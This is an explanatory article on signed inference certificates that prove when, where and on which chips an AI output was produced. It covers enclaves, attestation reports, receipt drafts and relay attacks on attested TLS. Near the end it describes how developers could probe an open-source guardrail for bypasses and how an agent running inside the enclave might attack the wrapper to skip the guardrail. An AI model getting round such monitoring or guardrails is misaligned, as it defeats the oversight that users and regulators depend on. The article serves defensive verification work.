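# Proving when, where and on which chips an AI output was produced, by attesting the process that produced it

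## What an inference certificate claims, and the tools behind it

An inference certificate is a signed document recording when, where and on which chips an AI model produced a particular output. (Inference means running a trained model on new input.) Suppose a hospital sends a prompt about a patient to a company that runs a model on its own servers. The hospital wants proof that a machine in the European Union produced the answer, that it did so within a few seconds on a stated morning, and that the work ran on one named graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in a large model. The company can assert all of this, but it may have a motive to misstate the facts, since its European servers could be full that morning while cheaper ones are idle on another continent. A certificate should let the hospital check the company's assertion, and let a regulator check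 it again a year later.

The answer's text can't show where it was produced, because the same model can return the same words from Dublin or Singapore. In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) describe a Nokia Bell Labs system for certifying datasets, models and software, and they call properties like location ephemeral. Anyone who later gets a dataset can recompute a persistent property, such as the average of a column. A computation's location can't be recovered this way, so something has to record it while the computation runs. One of their two main examples is similar to the hospital's problem. European data protection law and the EU AI Act restrict where organisations may process data, and an organisation that wants to show compliance afterwards needs a record made at the time.

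### The sealed computation proposal

The claims that interest the hospital appear together in a proposal called sealed computation. Paul Bricman, its only named author, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 29 April 2025 on behalf of Noema Research. The proposal consists of a protocol and a list of assumptions. It has no implementation or measurements, though Noema wrote that it was working towards a service of this kind.

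The proposal concerns a host, meaning the organisation that owns or operates the server and may have reason to lie about it. For a given output, the host should be able to prove four things:

- the output came into being during a stated time period;
- it did so in a stated geographical region;
- it came from one unique chip (this particular Nvidia H100, as opposed to some H100 or other);
- appropriate monitoring of the workload took place, the workload being the program that runs the model.

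The monitoring claim is of little use to the hospital, but it is the reason for the proposal. Noema wants to place monitoring programs, which it calls virtual embassies, inside the AI deployments of companies that agree to host them. A companion post, *Reverse Engineering the Memory Layout of GPU Inference*, gives examples of what they should report, such as how much autonomous hacking an organisation has sold to customers in one jurisdiction. In the sealed computation design, the embassy, more plainly called a supervisor, is a small open-source program that runs beside the workload, isolates it on request and signs statements about it.

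Monitoring is also the least developed of the four claims. For the companion post, Noema's researchers rewrote GPU programs to keep approximate counts of their accesses to each page of memory. They then trained a small neural network on about 1,000 generated inference runs to label each page by its contents, such as model parameters or output scores. On runs it had not seen before, the network labelled 95% of pages correctly, compared with about 33% for always guessing the most common label. That is a good result for finding things in memory. The researchers leave to other work the separate problem of using those contents to work out what the model is doing, such as whether it is helping with an intrusion. They also leave for later the case of a host that actively interferes. The claims about time, place and chips do not depend on this monitoring work.

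To make it easy for a company to agree, the design must let hosts keep their inference code secret and run ordinary workloads unchanged, with an extra interface only where the host wants certificates. The proposal also asks for negligible overhead and for workloads to keep their normal internet connection by default.

Because the workload's code is secret, nobody outside the company can read it to confirm that the program does its own work and doesn't forward prompts to a server elsewhere. The proposal therefore has the hospital distrust the workload entirely and trust the supervisor, whose source anyone can read, and the hardware underneath. The resulting certificate describes the conditions under which the workload ran, and the model's identity is not among its four claims. The company could switch to a smaller, cheaper model without telling the hospital and still produce a valid certificate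 for time, region and chip.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the hospital's certificate contains the hash of the answer, the hospital can check the text it received by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. Inputs can be hashed too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The agency records one hash of the file the applicant sent and another of the cleaned-up text that went to the model, so that an auditor can look for undisclosed changes between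 the two.

A hash hides text only when the text is hard to guess. Someone who suspects the prompt was one of a few thousand likely sentences can hash them all and look for a match, so the hospital shouldn't treat the hash of a short prompt about a patient as anonymous.

The holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature over a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature establishes that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but it is not evidence that the document's contents are true. The hospital also has to know whose key it is checking against. It usually learns this through a chain of signed statements, in which each key is used to sign a statement about the next. The chain starts with a public key that the hospital already holds and has decided to trust. For an inference certificate, that first key belongs to the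 maker of the processor.

A nonce is a fresh random number chosen by the party that wants proof. Without one, the company could obtain a genuine signed statement from a European server on Monday and attach it to everything it sends for the rest of the week. So the hospital puts a new nonce in each request and accepts only statements that contain it. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the statement was signed after the hospital chose it, though the nonce alone can't show how long after.

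### Enclaves, measurements and attestation reports

All of these tools work on an ordinary computer, but there the company controls the secret keys and the software that uses them, so it could sign anything. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, takes away some of that control because the processor isolates it from the operator's other software. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and neither the machine's operating system nor its hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read it. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA all do this for whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100 brings similar protection to the GPU.

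In the hospital's case, the supervisor and the workload share one enclave. The supervisor has the privileges of the enclave's operating system, and the workload runs in a container, a restricted compartment under that operating system, so the supervisor can cut the workload off from other machines while the workload processes the prompt. The company's administrators are outside the enclave, so they can't edit the supervisor as it runs.

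Isolation is of little use to the hospital unless it knows what software is running in the enclave. A hash of the loaded software, called the measurement, identifies that software exactly. If someone at the company changes one line of the supervisor so that it always reports a European location, the measurement will no longer match that of the published version.

That comparison needs a reference value, which is a known-good measurement from a source the hospital trusts. If the software is open source, anyone can compute the value by building the program, provided that the same source code always compiles to the same bytes. Users of confidential software can't do this, so, as Akkus and Rimac point out, they have to trust the value the provider publishes. This is why the sealed computation design works with a secret workload but would not work with a secret supervisor.

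A measurement taken at launch covers only the initial code and configuration. An administrator can later install a package on the running virtual machine without changing that measurement. Akkus and Rimac address this by giving sole control over administration to a separate enclave that can itself be attested. The sealed computation proposal relies on a chain of measurements that starts at boot and continues while the system runs.

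The last tool is the attestation report, a statement signed by the hardware. It contains the enclave's measurement and a short field that the enclave fills itself (64 bytes on both TDX and SEV-SNP), which can hold the hospital's nonce. The hardware signs the report with the attestation key, which the chip maker has certified and the host is not supposed to be able to extract.

The hardware computes the report's measurement itself, but it signs the short field without checking the contents. The signature therefore shows only that software with this measurement wrote those bytes. If the supervisor writes "European Union, 9:14 a.m." into the field, the processor will sign it whether or not it is true. The hospital can trust the time and place only as much as it trusts the method the supervisor's code used to determine them.

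### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets one party find out what software another party's machine is running. RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023, defines the standard terms. The machine being examined, called the attester, produces evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically the chip maker, gives the verifier the certificates for the attestation key, and a reference value provider gives it the known-good measurements.

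For the hospital, the procedure runs like this:

1. The hospital generates a nonce and sends it to the company's server.
2. The enclave on the server, as attester, places the nonce in the short field and asks the hardware for an attestation report. That report is the evidence.
3. The verifier makes three checks, which Bicakci sets out. The signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificate chain, the measurement must match a trusted reference value, and the nonce must be fresh.
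4. The verifier issues its verdict, and the hospital, as relying party, decides whether to go ahead.

Bicakci has one party both check the evidence and rely on the result, which the standard allows. A hospital would more likely use someone else's verifier, because appraising evidence requires keeping up with firmware versions, withdrawn certificates and new releases of the supervisor. Microsoft and Intel both offer verification services. Delegation adds another party that the hospital must trust, and if the host runs the verifier, the hospital is again relying on the host's word. RFC 9334 describes two ways for the hospital to get the verdict. In the "background-check" model, the hospital forwards the evidence to a verifier of its choosing. In the "passport" model, the server gets a verdict first and presents it to anyone who asks, which saves work but means the hospital must check how old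 the verdict is.

The hospital also has to decide whether the verdict is good enough for a prompt about a patient. A measurement might match a genuine release of the supervisor from last spring that has a known bug, and the hospital may want a stricter policy than the company's other customers. According to Bicakci, the strength of the evidence depends on the enclave technology, how current the list of reference values is, and how far one trusts the hardware vendor's attestation infrastructure.

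### A signed answer, an attested machine and a certified output

The hospital would learn quite different things from a company's signature on its output, an attestation of the company's machine and a certificate for one output. All three involve a valid signature and are easy to confuse.

Suppose first that the company signs the answer with its own key. The hospital then knows that the company issued this exact text, and the company will struggle to disown it later, which could matter a lot in a malpractice dispute. If the signed message also says that the answer was processed in the EU, the hospital has a promise from the company that it can show to a court. But the signature doesn't prove where the processing happened, because the company controls the key and can easily sign a false statement.

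An attestation of the company's machine replaces part of that promise with evidence from the chip maker's hardware. The hospital learns that a genuine processor was running a known version of the supervisor when it answered the challenge. But the exchange doesn't include the patient's answer, so the company could pass the attestation with a server in Dublin and have a server in Singapore write the answer. Akkus and Rimac observe that enclaves are usually used in a two-party setting, where a client examines a service before using it. That suits a hospital deciding whether to send its prompt, but it is much less useful to a regulator who was not part of the exchange and wants to check one answer from last year.

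A certificate for one output has to combine the hash of the answer, the hospital's nonce, the measurement, and the supervisor's statements about time, place and chips, under a signature that traces back to the attested enclave. In Akkus and Rimac's system, anyone can verify such a document, even after the enclave no longer exists. The record that Bicakci proposes for each grant application similarly contains a timestamp, hashes of the input, and the output. But it also includes a measurement of the model and the scoring rubric, so an auditor with the right reference values can confirm which model scored an application without the applicants ever seeing the model. Under sealed computation, the hospital would learn the region and the chip but nothing about the model.

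A valid certificate would therefore let the hospital conclude roughly that, between two stated times, an isolated program inside an enclave in the EU, with the named GPU available to it, committed to an answer with this hash. The program might still have left the GPU idle and returned a stored reply. Bicakci is also explicit that attestation cannot certify a good decision, and a valid certificate could accompany a wrong diagnosis.

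How far the conclusion can be trusted depends on parts that the certificate format does not supply. Akkus and Rimac treat measuring location accurately as a separate task and demonstrate it only with a proof of concept. They also assume that the enclave's protections hold, and leave physical attacks out of scope. That assumption is riskier for the hospital, because the party it is checking has the server in its own building.

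## Tying an output to one running program

The supervisor can tie an answer to an attestation report in two ways. It can request a new report for every answer, with a hash of that answer in the report's free field. Or it can request one report at start-up, use the free field to certify its own signing key, and sign every answer with that key.

### A report for every output

When the workload has finished an answer, the supervisor computes a hash and asks the processor to sign a report that contains it:

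d = Hash(nonce, input, output)

report = Sign(attestation key; measurement, d)

The hospital has the nonce, the prompt and the answer, so it can compute d itself and compare it with the value in the report. The free field has room for a 512-bit hash but not for the supervisor's statements about time, place and chips, so the supervisor includes those statements in the hashed material and sends them in readable form alongside the report.

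The hash input also has to mark where each part ends. If the parts were simply joined together, a prompt ending in "not" with the answer "urgent" would give the same hash as the same prompt without its final "not" and with the answer "not urgent". Putting each part's length in front of it removes the ambiguity.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this construction for a related dispute. A developer runs an AI agent as an online service and claims that a guardrail, a program that screens for harmful or false content, checks every response. Users can't inspect the agent because its prompts are trade secrets. Jin and colleagues put an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and load the wrapper into a Nitro enclave, Amazon's version of the technology. They load the agent afterwards, so the measurement covers the wrapper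 but not the agent. The wrapper handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and it requests a new report for each response, with Hash(input, output) in the free field.

Their formula has no nonce, so a developer could answer a repeated question with last month's response and report, and the hashes and signatures would all still be correct.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) include more in each report. Their enclave fetches the record of an earlier safety audit, loads the model and hashes the weights (the numbers that training produced). It stops if the hash differs from that of the audited model. For every prompt, it returns a report covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take the report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The published protocol leaves out replay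 prevention, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need.

### A key for every process

With a per-process key, the hardware does its part once. The supervisor generates a key pair inside the enclave when it starts, and obtains a report covering the public key:

report = Sign(attestation key; measurement, Hash(public key))

For each answer it then makes an ordinary signature in software:

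signature = Sign(secret key; nonce, Hash(input), Hash(output), statements)

The hospital checks the report, learns which public key belongs to the supervisor, and from then on checks one signature per answer.

This means the hospital has to check more of the supervisor's source code. It has to confirm that the code creates the key inside the enclave, never copies it out, and uses it to sign only certificates. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires that the key be used for nothing else. If the same key also signed login tokens, someone might be able to pass off a token's signature as a certificate's.

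In both constructions, the supervisor must block the workload's access to signing. The processor measures the enclave as a whole, so a report requested by the secret workload would look identical to one requested by the supervisor. Under sealed computation, the supervisor controls the workload's container, so it can withhold both the report interface and the key. In Tsyrulnikov's draft, the workload signs its own receipts and the draft explicitly assumes the workload is honest, so a hospital that distrusts the workload couldn't use that design unchanged.

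### Cost, freshness, restarts and stolen keys

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Jarvinen and colleagues (2024) timed both constructions on one machine. They ran six small classifiers, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, inside an Intel SGX enclave. For each inference, the enclave certified the hashes of the model, input and output together. A hardware report took 23 to 32 milliseconds, and a signature with a per-process key took 0.2 to 4.8 milliseconds. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load and classify its input. Certifying with a report added nearly 4,000% to that time, and certifying with a signature added 117%.

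Those percentages are a poor guide to large language models, which take seconds to answer. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a report took 98 milliseconds, which added about 4% to an average response time of 2.4 to 2.8 seconds. Running inside the enclave added more delay, because encryption and network proxies slowed responses and guardrail checks by 25% to 38%. The user's check of the report took 5 milliseconds. Throughput is the stronger reason to use per-process keys. A machine that made its reports one after another at 98 milliseconds each could issue only about ten a second, which is too slow for a busy API.

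Hashing the model can take longer than producing either kind of signature. The largest classifier in *Laminator* was 59 megabytes, and hashing it took the enclave 97 milliseconds per inference, over three times as long as producing the report. At that rate, a 16-gigabyte model would take about 26 seconds. A server for large models would have to hash the weights once, when it loads them, and protect the loaded copy from then on.

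Schnabl and colleagues' figures look much worse, mainly because Nitro enclaves had no GPU. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second in the enclave and 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without one. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary cores, and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine, and moving from the GPU to ordinary cores multiplied it by about 22. They expect a production version on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

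A per-output report gives stronger evidence of freshness than a per-process key. The hardware signs the hospital's nonce, so the processor must have signed a report about this machine after the hospital sent its prompt. With a per-process key, only the supervisor signs the hospital's nonce. The hardware's report may be weeks old, and it doesn't cover anything that changed in the enclave after start-up. The supervisor can keep the report more recent by requesting a new one for the same key every hour, each with a new nonce.

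A restart doesn't affect per-output reports, because the new process has the same measurement as the old one. But a copy of the supervisor on another server also has that measurement, so the reports identify the program that produced an answer but not the particular run, unless the statements name the machine or the process. A per-process key does identify the run. The secret key exists only in the enclave's memory and disappears when the process ends, so answers signed under one public key all came from the same run, provided that nobody copied the secret key. After a restart, the old report must be kept, because nobody can check the old certificates without it. Per-process keys also reduce privacy because, as Tsyrulnikov points out, anyone who collects the receipts can link all of one process's work.

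Theft is the greatest weakness of per-process keys. With per-output reports, an attacker who gets into the enclave for a minute can request false reports only during that minute. But an attacker who steals a process key can keep signing from anywhere, claiming any time and region, until verifiers stop accepting the key. Short key lifetimes limit the damage. Stealing the attestation key defeats both constructions, because the thief can sign whole reports.

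A hospital that sends a few hundred prompts a day seems better off with per-output reports, because the delay is small and there is one less key to lose. A large API provider would more likely choose per-process keys and replace them often.

### The hospital's certificate and how to check it

Suppose the company uses a per-process key. The hospital's certificate would then contain:

- the nonce that the hospital sent;
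- a hash of the prompt and a hash of the answer;
- the earliest and latest times at which the machine could have produced the answer;
- the region;
- the identity of the GPU;
- the supervisor's public key;
- the supervisor's signature over all of the above;
- the attestation report, which holds the measurement and the hash of the public key, with the chip maker's certificates.

The hospital, or a verifier working for it, makes these checks in order:

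1. **The report's signature leads back to the chip maker.** This stops the company from writing its own report and signing it with a key that no chip maker certified.
2. **The measurement matches a published release of the supervisor, debug mode is off, and the firmware is current.** This stops an altered supervisor that always writes "European Union". It also stops a genuine supervisor running in debug mode, where the host may be able to read the enclave's memory.
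3. **The hash of the public key matches the one in the report.** Without this check, the company could take a genuine report from its Dublin server and attach it to a key generated on a laptop.
4. **The supervisor's signature is valid.** The company can't change "Singapore" to "Ireland" after the supervisor has signed.
5. **The nonce is the one the hospital sent.** This stops an old certificate from being reused for a repeated prompt.
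6. **Both hashes match the hospital's own copies.** If the company shortened the prompt to save money, or edited the answer afterwards, one of them won't match.
7. **The time, region and GPU are the ones the hospital asked for.** A perfectly valid certificate may record that the work happened in Singapore.

A relay passes all seven checks, and so does a workload that forwards the prompt to another machine. A regulator who looks at the certificate a year later can repeat every check except the fifth. The nonce shows freshness only to the party that chose it, so the regulator has to trust the hospital about when it sent the nonce.

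Jin and colleagues tested three of these forgeries on their own system. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in 100, and verification failed every time. These results are good evidence that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but the trials didn't test the enclave or replay an old response.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, included a replay attack in his tests. He used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), normally a security chip that keeps running hashes of the software a machine loads. On request, the TPM signs these hashes in a statement called a quote, which can also include data supplied by the caller. Sokolov supplied a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome together with a nonce, and he reserved one of the TPM's registers for a hash standing for the model.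 The quote passed when nothing had been altered. When he changed the model's hash, the signature stayed valid but the comparison with the reference value failed. The checks also failed when he replayed an old quote against a new nonce or substituted a different outcome.

The TPM in this experiment was an emulator, a program running on Sokolov's workstation. Anyone who controls such a workstation also controls the keys the TPM is supposed to protect, so the result gives no evidence that the scheme would hold against a dishonest host. The record was synthetic, the model hash didn't correspond to a real model, and the verifier was a minimal stand-in that didn't check a manufacturer's certificates. Sokolov states all of this and claims only to have demonstrated feasibility. The experiment does show that the nonce, the outcome and the model hash fit into one quote, and that each kind of tampering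 produces a distinct failure.

### Agreeing on the bytes

The sixth check works only if the hospital and the supervisor hash the same bytes. A gateway between them may add a default setting, reorder the fields of the request or insert a policy instruction. Any of these changes the hash, so the check fails even when the change is harmless.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension to existing model APIs that deals with this. Both sides first put the request into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and one way of writing each number. The client then chooses what the hash should cover: the whole request, everything except some named fields, or only the named fields. A hash of only the named fields also records which of them were absent, so that a gateway can't add one undetected. An intermediary that the client trusts may rewrite the request, but it must sign a receipt linking the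 hash of what it received to the hash of what it passed on.

Answers often arrive in pieces as the model writes them. AEX covers these with a chain of hashes that starts from the request:

chain(0) = Hash(request hash)

chain(i) = Hash(chain(i − 1), Hash(i, piece i))

The signer signs the last value. If anyone drops, reorders or alters a piece, the client's own chain ends in a different value. The signer can also sign intermediate values, so that a client whose connection breaks can still verify the first part of the output.

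Guan's prototype checked the signed objects in a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across five scenarios. Everything ran on one computer with a simulated model provider, so the figures don't measure the performance of a production service. The design also doesn't specify who signs. An enclave could sign, but so could the provider or a gateway with an ordinary key, and then the hospital would again have to rely on the company's promise. AEX specifies what the parties hash, but it needs attestation to supply the evidence about the machine.

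### The Attested Inference Receipt draft

Tsyrulnikov's draft is the most detailed attempt so far at a standard certificate for a single inference. The version of July 2026 has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The draft classifies every field by how a reader could confirm it, and most can't be confirmed at all:

| How a reader can confirm the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| Not at all; the field rests on the signer's word | issuer, time of issue, receipt number, format version, model name, model version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode, method of hashing the model (optional) |
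| By comparing it with something the reader holds | model hash, request hash, response hash, nonce (optional) |
| By obtaining and checking the attestation report | hash of the attestation report, enclave measurements |

The time of issue is in the first row because it comes from the workload's clock, which on Amazon's Nitro enclaves is the host's clock. The security mode can be "production" or "evaluation". Under the draft, verifiers are to give "production" no weight. The field exists so that honest operators can mark receipts from test systems as worthless.

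The draft separates checking the receipt from checking the platform. A receipt check covers the format, the signature, the presence and form of each field, and the reader's own policy, such as a maximum age. It can succeed without anyone examining an attestation report, in which case it shows only that the holder of some key signed a well-formed record. The draft forbids presenting that result as proof that an enclave was involved.

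For the platform check, the verifier obtains the report whose hash is in the receipt, validates it against the manufacturer's certificates, and confirms that it covers the receipt's signing key. It then compares the measurements in the receipt with those in the report and judges whether they are acceptable. On Intel TDX, the two measurement registers that can identify the application are optional. A dishonest workload could leave them out, and a verifier that compared only the registers present would learn which firmware was running but not which program. The draft therefore requires verifiers to insist on the registers they need.

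The demonstration version from Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, performs the full platform check on Nitro. On Intel TDX, its receipts refer to a report made at boot, while a separate report covers the signing key. Under the draft, that split doesn't count as proof of an enclave, so those receipts count only as signed logs. In February 2026 Cyntrisec issued receipts on a Google machine with an Nvidia H100, but they cover only the main processor, and the draft leaves GPU attestation to a separate procedure.

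The hospital couldn't use this format as it stands because it has no field for a region or a GPU. Verifiers must reject any receipt with an unknown field, so the company can't add those fields without a new version of the standard. Tsyrulnikov has also filed a patent disclosure about the draft with the IETF, which may matter to anyone considering adopting it.

One competing draft, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), also submitted to the IETF, defines a smaller record that ties an AI decision to a request hash under a published key. Its August version notes that the key inside a receipt shows that the receipt is unaltered, but not who issued it, so the reader has to get the issuer's key some other way. The smaller format is easier to implement, but without an attestation report covering the key, the hospital has to take the company's word for what a receipt records.

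### From "this program signed it" to "this model produced it"

A valid certificate identifies the program that signed the answer. It shows that a particular model wrote the answer only if the signing program loads and runs that model using code the verifier can examine.

*Laminator* meets this condition for small models. Its enclave runs known Python code that hashes the model file while reading it into memory, which prevents the host from swapping the file between hashing and loading. The same code then computes the output. The verifier also keeps a list of the kinds of claim each enclave measurement is approved for, so a program approved for reporting a dataset's statistics can't certify a model's output. *Attestable Audits* takes a similar approach and runs the model in a sandbox so that faulty or malicious model code can't interfere with the signing.

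Sealed computation gives this up so the company can keep its inference code secret. The supervisor could hash a file of weights as the workload opens it, but it couldn't tell whether the workload used those weights or a cheaper set hidden elsewhere in its own files. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the model is even harder to identify because the agents call GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine API server, but the certificate contains no evidence about what ran behind that server.

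Even a correct model hash identifies only the model's files, not the computation the server runs. Servers often compress the weights or merge operations to run faster, and Tsyrulnikov notes that the running model can then differ numerically from the one in the hashed files.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an auditor who reruns a model on the same prompt can get a different answer even when everyone was honest. Sokolov points out that the original output is still tied to the machine's attested state, but the auditor can no longer derive that output independently. To do so, the auditor would need a record of the sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator, and would have to rerun the model on an identical numerical setup. The setup matters because processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and with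 limited precision the order can change the sum.

Random sampling also lets a dishonest host choose among answers. The company could have the model answer the hospital's prompt twenty times, pick the answer that suits it, and request a certificate for only that one. Every statement in the certificate would still be true. A supervisor could refuse to start a second answer for the same nonce, but a restart would erase its record of used nonces. The hospital would need a rule that still applies after a restart, or a deadline too short for repeated attempts.

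The remaining problem is that a program can behave badly even when everybody can read it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The certificate shows that the guardrail ran, so it would also accompany the 46% that the guardrail missed. The guardrail has to be open source for users to recognise its measurement, which lets a malicious developer test ways around it on a private copy until one works. The agent could also attack the wrapper, since both run inside the same enclave. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code. They warn developers not to advertise the system as a proof of safety.

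The hospital has the same problem if a published version of the supervisor has a bug that lets the workload reach the signing key. Somebody has to find the bug and withdraw the reference value, and certificates issued before then will still look sound.

### What companies offer in 2026

In *Beyond Training*, published on 10 September, Ansari (2026) uses the documentation of AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI to rate twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use. One is a certificate for each output, binding that output to its input, the model's weights and the enclave's configuration. None of the four companies sells such certificates or offers inference inside an attested enclave through its model API, although Amazon and Google rent out enclaves and Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs support them.

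Two of the four, Anthropic and Google, sign some of their models' output. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that its Claude models produce before an answer, and Google signs Gemini's reasoning and its calls to outside tools. The signatures let the provider recognise its own material when a customer sends it back in a later request. Google's API rejects some requests if the signature is missing. Ansari describes this as continuity that the provider authenticates, rather than provenance that a third party can verify. For the hospital, it is a company's signature on part of its own output, with no evidence about the machine that produced it.

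Ansari's finding holds for those four but doesn't show that nobody sells per-output certificates. Smaller hosts that rent out models running in enclaves were outside the sample, and one of them could sign every response without contradicting the finding. Cyntrisec's demonstration gateway already comes close to this. It accepts a client's nonce with an ordinary API request and returns a receipt that contains the nonce.

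A service that says it signs every response may offer much less than a certificate. The hospital should check who holds the signing key and whether an attestation report covers it, whether each signature includes the hospital's nonce and both hashes, and whether anyone outside the company can review the signing program. Anthropic's and Google's reasoning signatures fail the check on the key. Cyntrisec's Nitro receipts can pass the checks on the key, the nonce and the hashes, but they depend on a platform where Schnabl and colleagues had to run their model without a GPU.

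Ansari puts per-output certificates in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research, compared with two or three for enclave inference itself. That estimate looks too pessimistic for the certificate the hospital wants. Once a provider runs its models in enclaves, the extra signature takes milliseconds, and sealed computation drops one of the hard parts of Ansari's definition, the link to the model's weights. The GPU is a more serious obstacle, because the most developed receipt format still doesn't cover it.

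## Making sure the attested machine is the one that answered

Suppose the company runs the same release of the supervisor on forty servers, ten in Dublin and thirty in Singapore. All forty have the same measurement, so a genuine report shows the hospital that a copy is running on genuine hardware, but not which of the forty is at the other end of the hospital's connection.

A hospital that only cared whether a guardrail had screened the answer would lose nothing if the company swapped one server for a copy. But location and chip are specific to each machine. An inspector may have seen the server in Dublin, or a nearby computer may have timed its replies to check that it is close, but neither observation applies to a copy in Singapore.

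### Where a report can go in a TLS connection

The hospital would send its prompt over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections. Each connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and the server exchange random numbers and temporary public values called key shares. Both sides use the key shares to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't work out. The server also sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a name such as eu.company.example. The server then signs the handshake so far with the matching secret key to prove that it holds it. Both sides use the shared secret to derive keys for the rest of the handshake and then the keys that encrypt the data.

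A TLS certificate authenticates a server's name but not the software it runs. Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection. Designs differ in when the hardware signs the report, which limits what the report can cover.

Before the handshake in Intel's RA-TLS, the enclave obtains a report for its public key, as it would for a per-process signing key, and puts the report into a self-signed certificate. The report covers the key but nothing specific to a connection, so the client can't tell how old the report is.

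**During the handshake.** The client sends a nonce in its opening message, and the server requests a report while the handshake is under way. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, sets out the version in TLS-a, a draft submitted to the IETF. In simplified form:

report = Sign(attestation key; measurement, nonce, Hash(public key))

This report is fresh, but it covers only a nonce and a key. The hardware signs it before the keys that will encrypt the hospital's prompt exist.

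**After the handshake.** The client and server first complete an ordinary handshake with an ordinary certificate. The client then sends a request with a unique label, and the server obtains a report that covers the label and a value exported from the connection:

report = Sign(attestation key; measurement, Hash(label, exported value))

Both sides compute the exported value from the connection's secrets, so another connection would give a different value. This method adds an exchange before the hospital can send its prompt. The client can repeat the exchange while the connection stays open, which is useful because the server's state may change after the handshake.

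According to *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025), designs that modify the handshake also don't work with existing clients, and those that put reports into certificates don't work with existing certificate authorities.

### Connections that end at a different server

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a paper for the AsiaCCS security conference, analysed RA-TLS and TLS-a with formal methods. They used ProVerif, a program that takes a description of a protocol and its goals and searches for a way to break them by intercepting, altering or inventing messages. In his 2025 talk on the work, Sardar listed the goals:

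- the usual TLS goals, above all that the client reaches the server it named;
- the integrity and freshness of the statements in the report;
- a link between the two, so that a report from one connection is useless in another and comes from the same server that the client authenticated.

The model covers cases where the server's long-term key, and even the attestation key, leaks. It assumes that the client has correct reference values, and it doesn't cover changes made to the software after it is checked but before it is used.

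Neither protocol verified the server's identity. Both send the report in place of the usual certificate, so no certificate authority vouches for the server's name. The measurement doesn't include the name either. An attacker can therefore divert a connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in an enclave. One of Sardar's slides shows a client redirected to a different data centre, which is what the hospital wants to rule out.

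If every enclave is sound, a diverted prompt still reaches a program the hospital accepts, though in the wrong country. The danger is greater if even one enclave is compromised, because Sardar and colleagues note that an attacker could use it against attested TLS connections everywhere. The hospital's prompt would be at risk even if the company guarded all its own servers well, since the compromised enclave could be on somebody else's.

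### Reports that come from another machine

In a diversion, the server that the client reaches presents its own report, while in a relay it presents another machine's. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied relays, starting from a handshake design that already fixed the diversion problem. They tested seven ways to tie a report to the handshake: the client's TLS random number, a separate attestation nonce, a value exported early in the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

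All seven allowed relay attacks, so the hospital could check a genuine report from Dublin and then encrypt its prompt to a machine somewhere else. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the paper on it.

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp inside enclaves, illustrates the difference between replaying an old report and relaying a new one from another machine. The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that an attacker who compromised one session could originally have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server. Meta responded by adding the client's TLS random number to every report, and Trail of Bits concluded that this tied each report to one connection. The number does rule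 out old reports, but it isn't secret, so its presence doesn't show that the report came from the machine on this connection. The audit did not find this relay problem, and Sardar notes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that the auditors used no formal methods.

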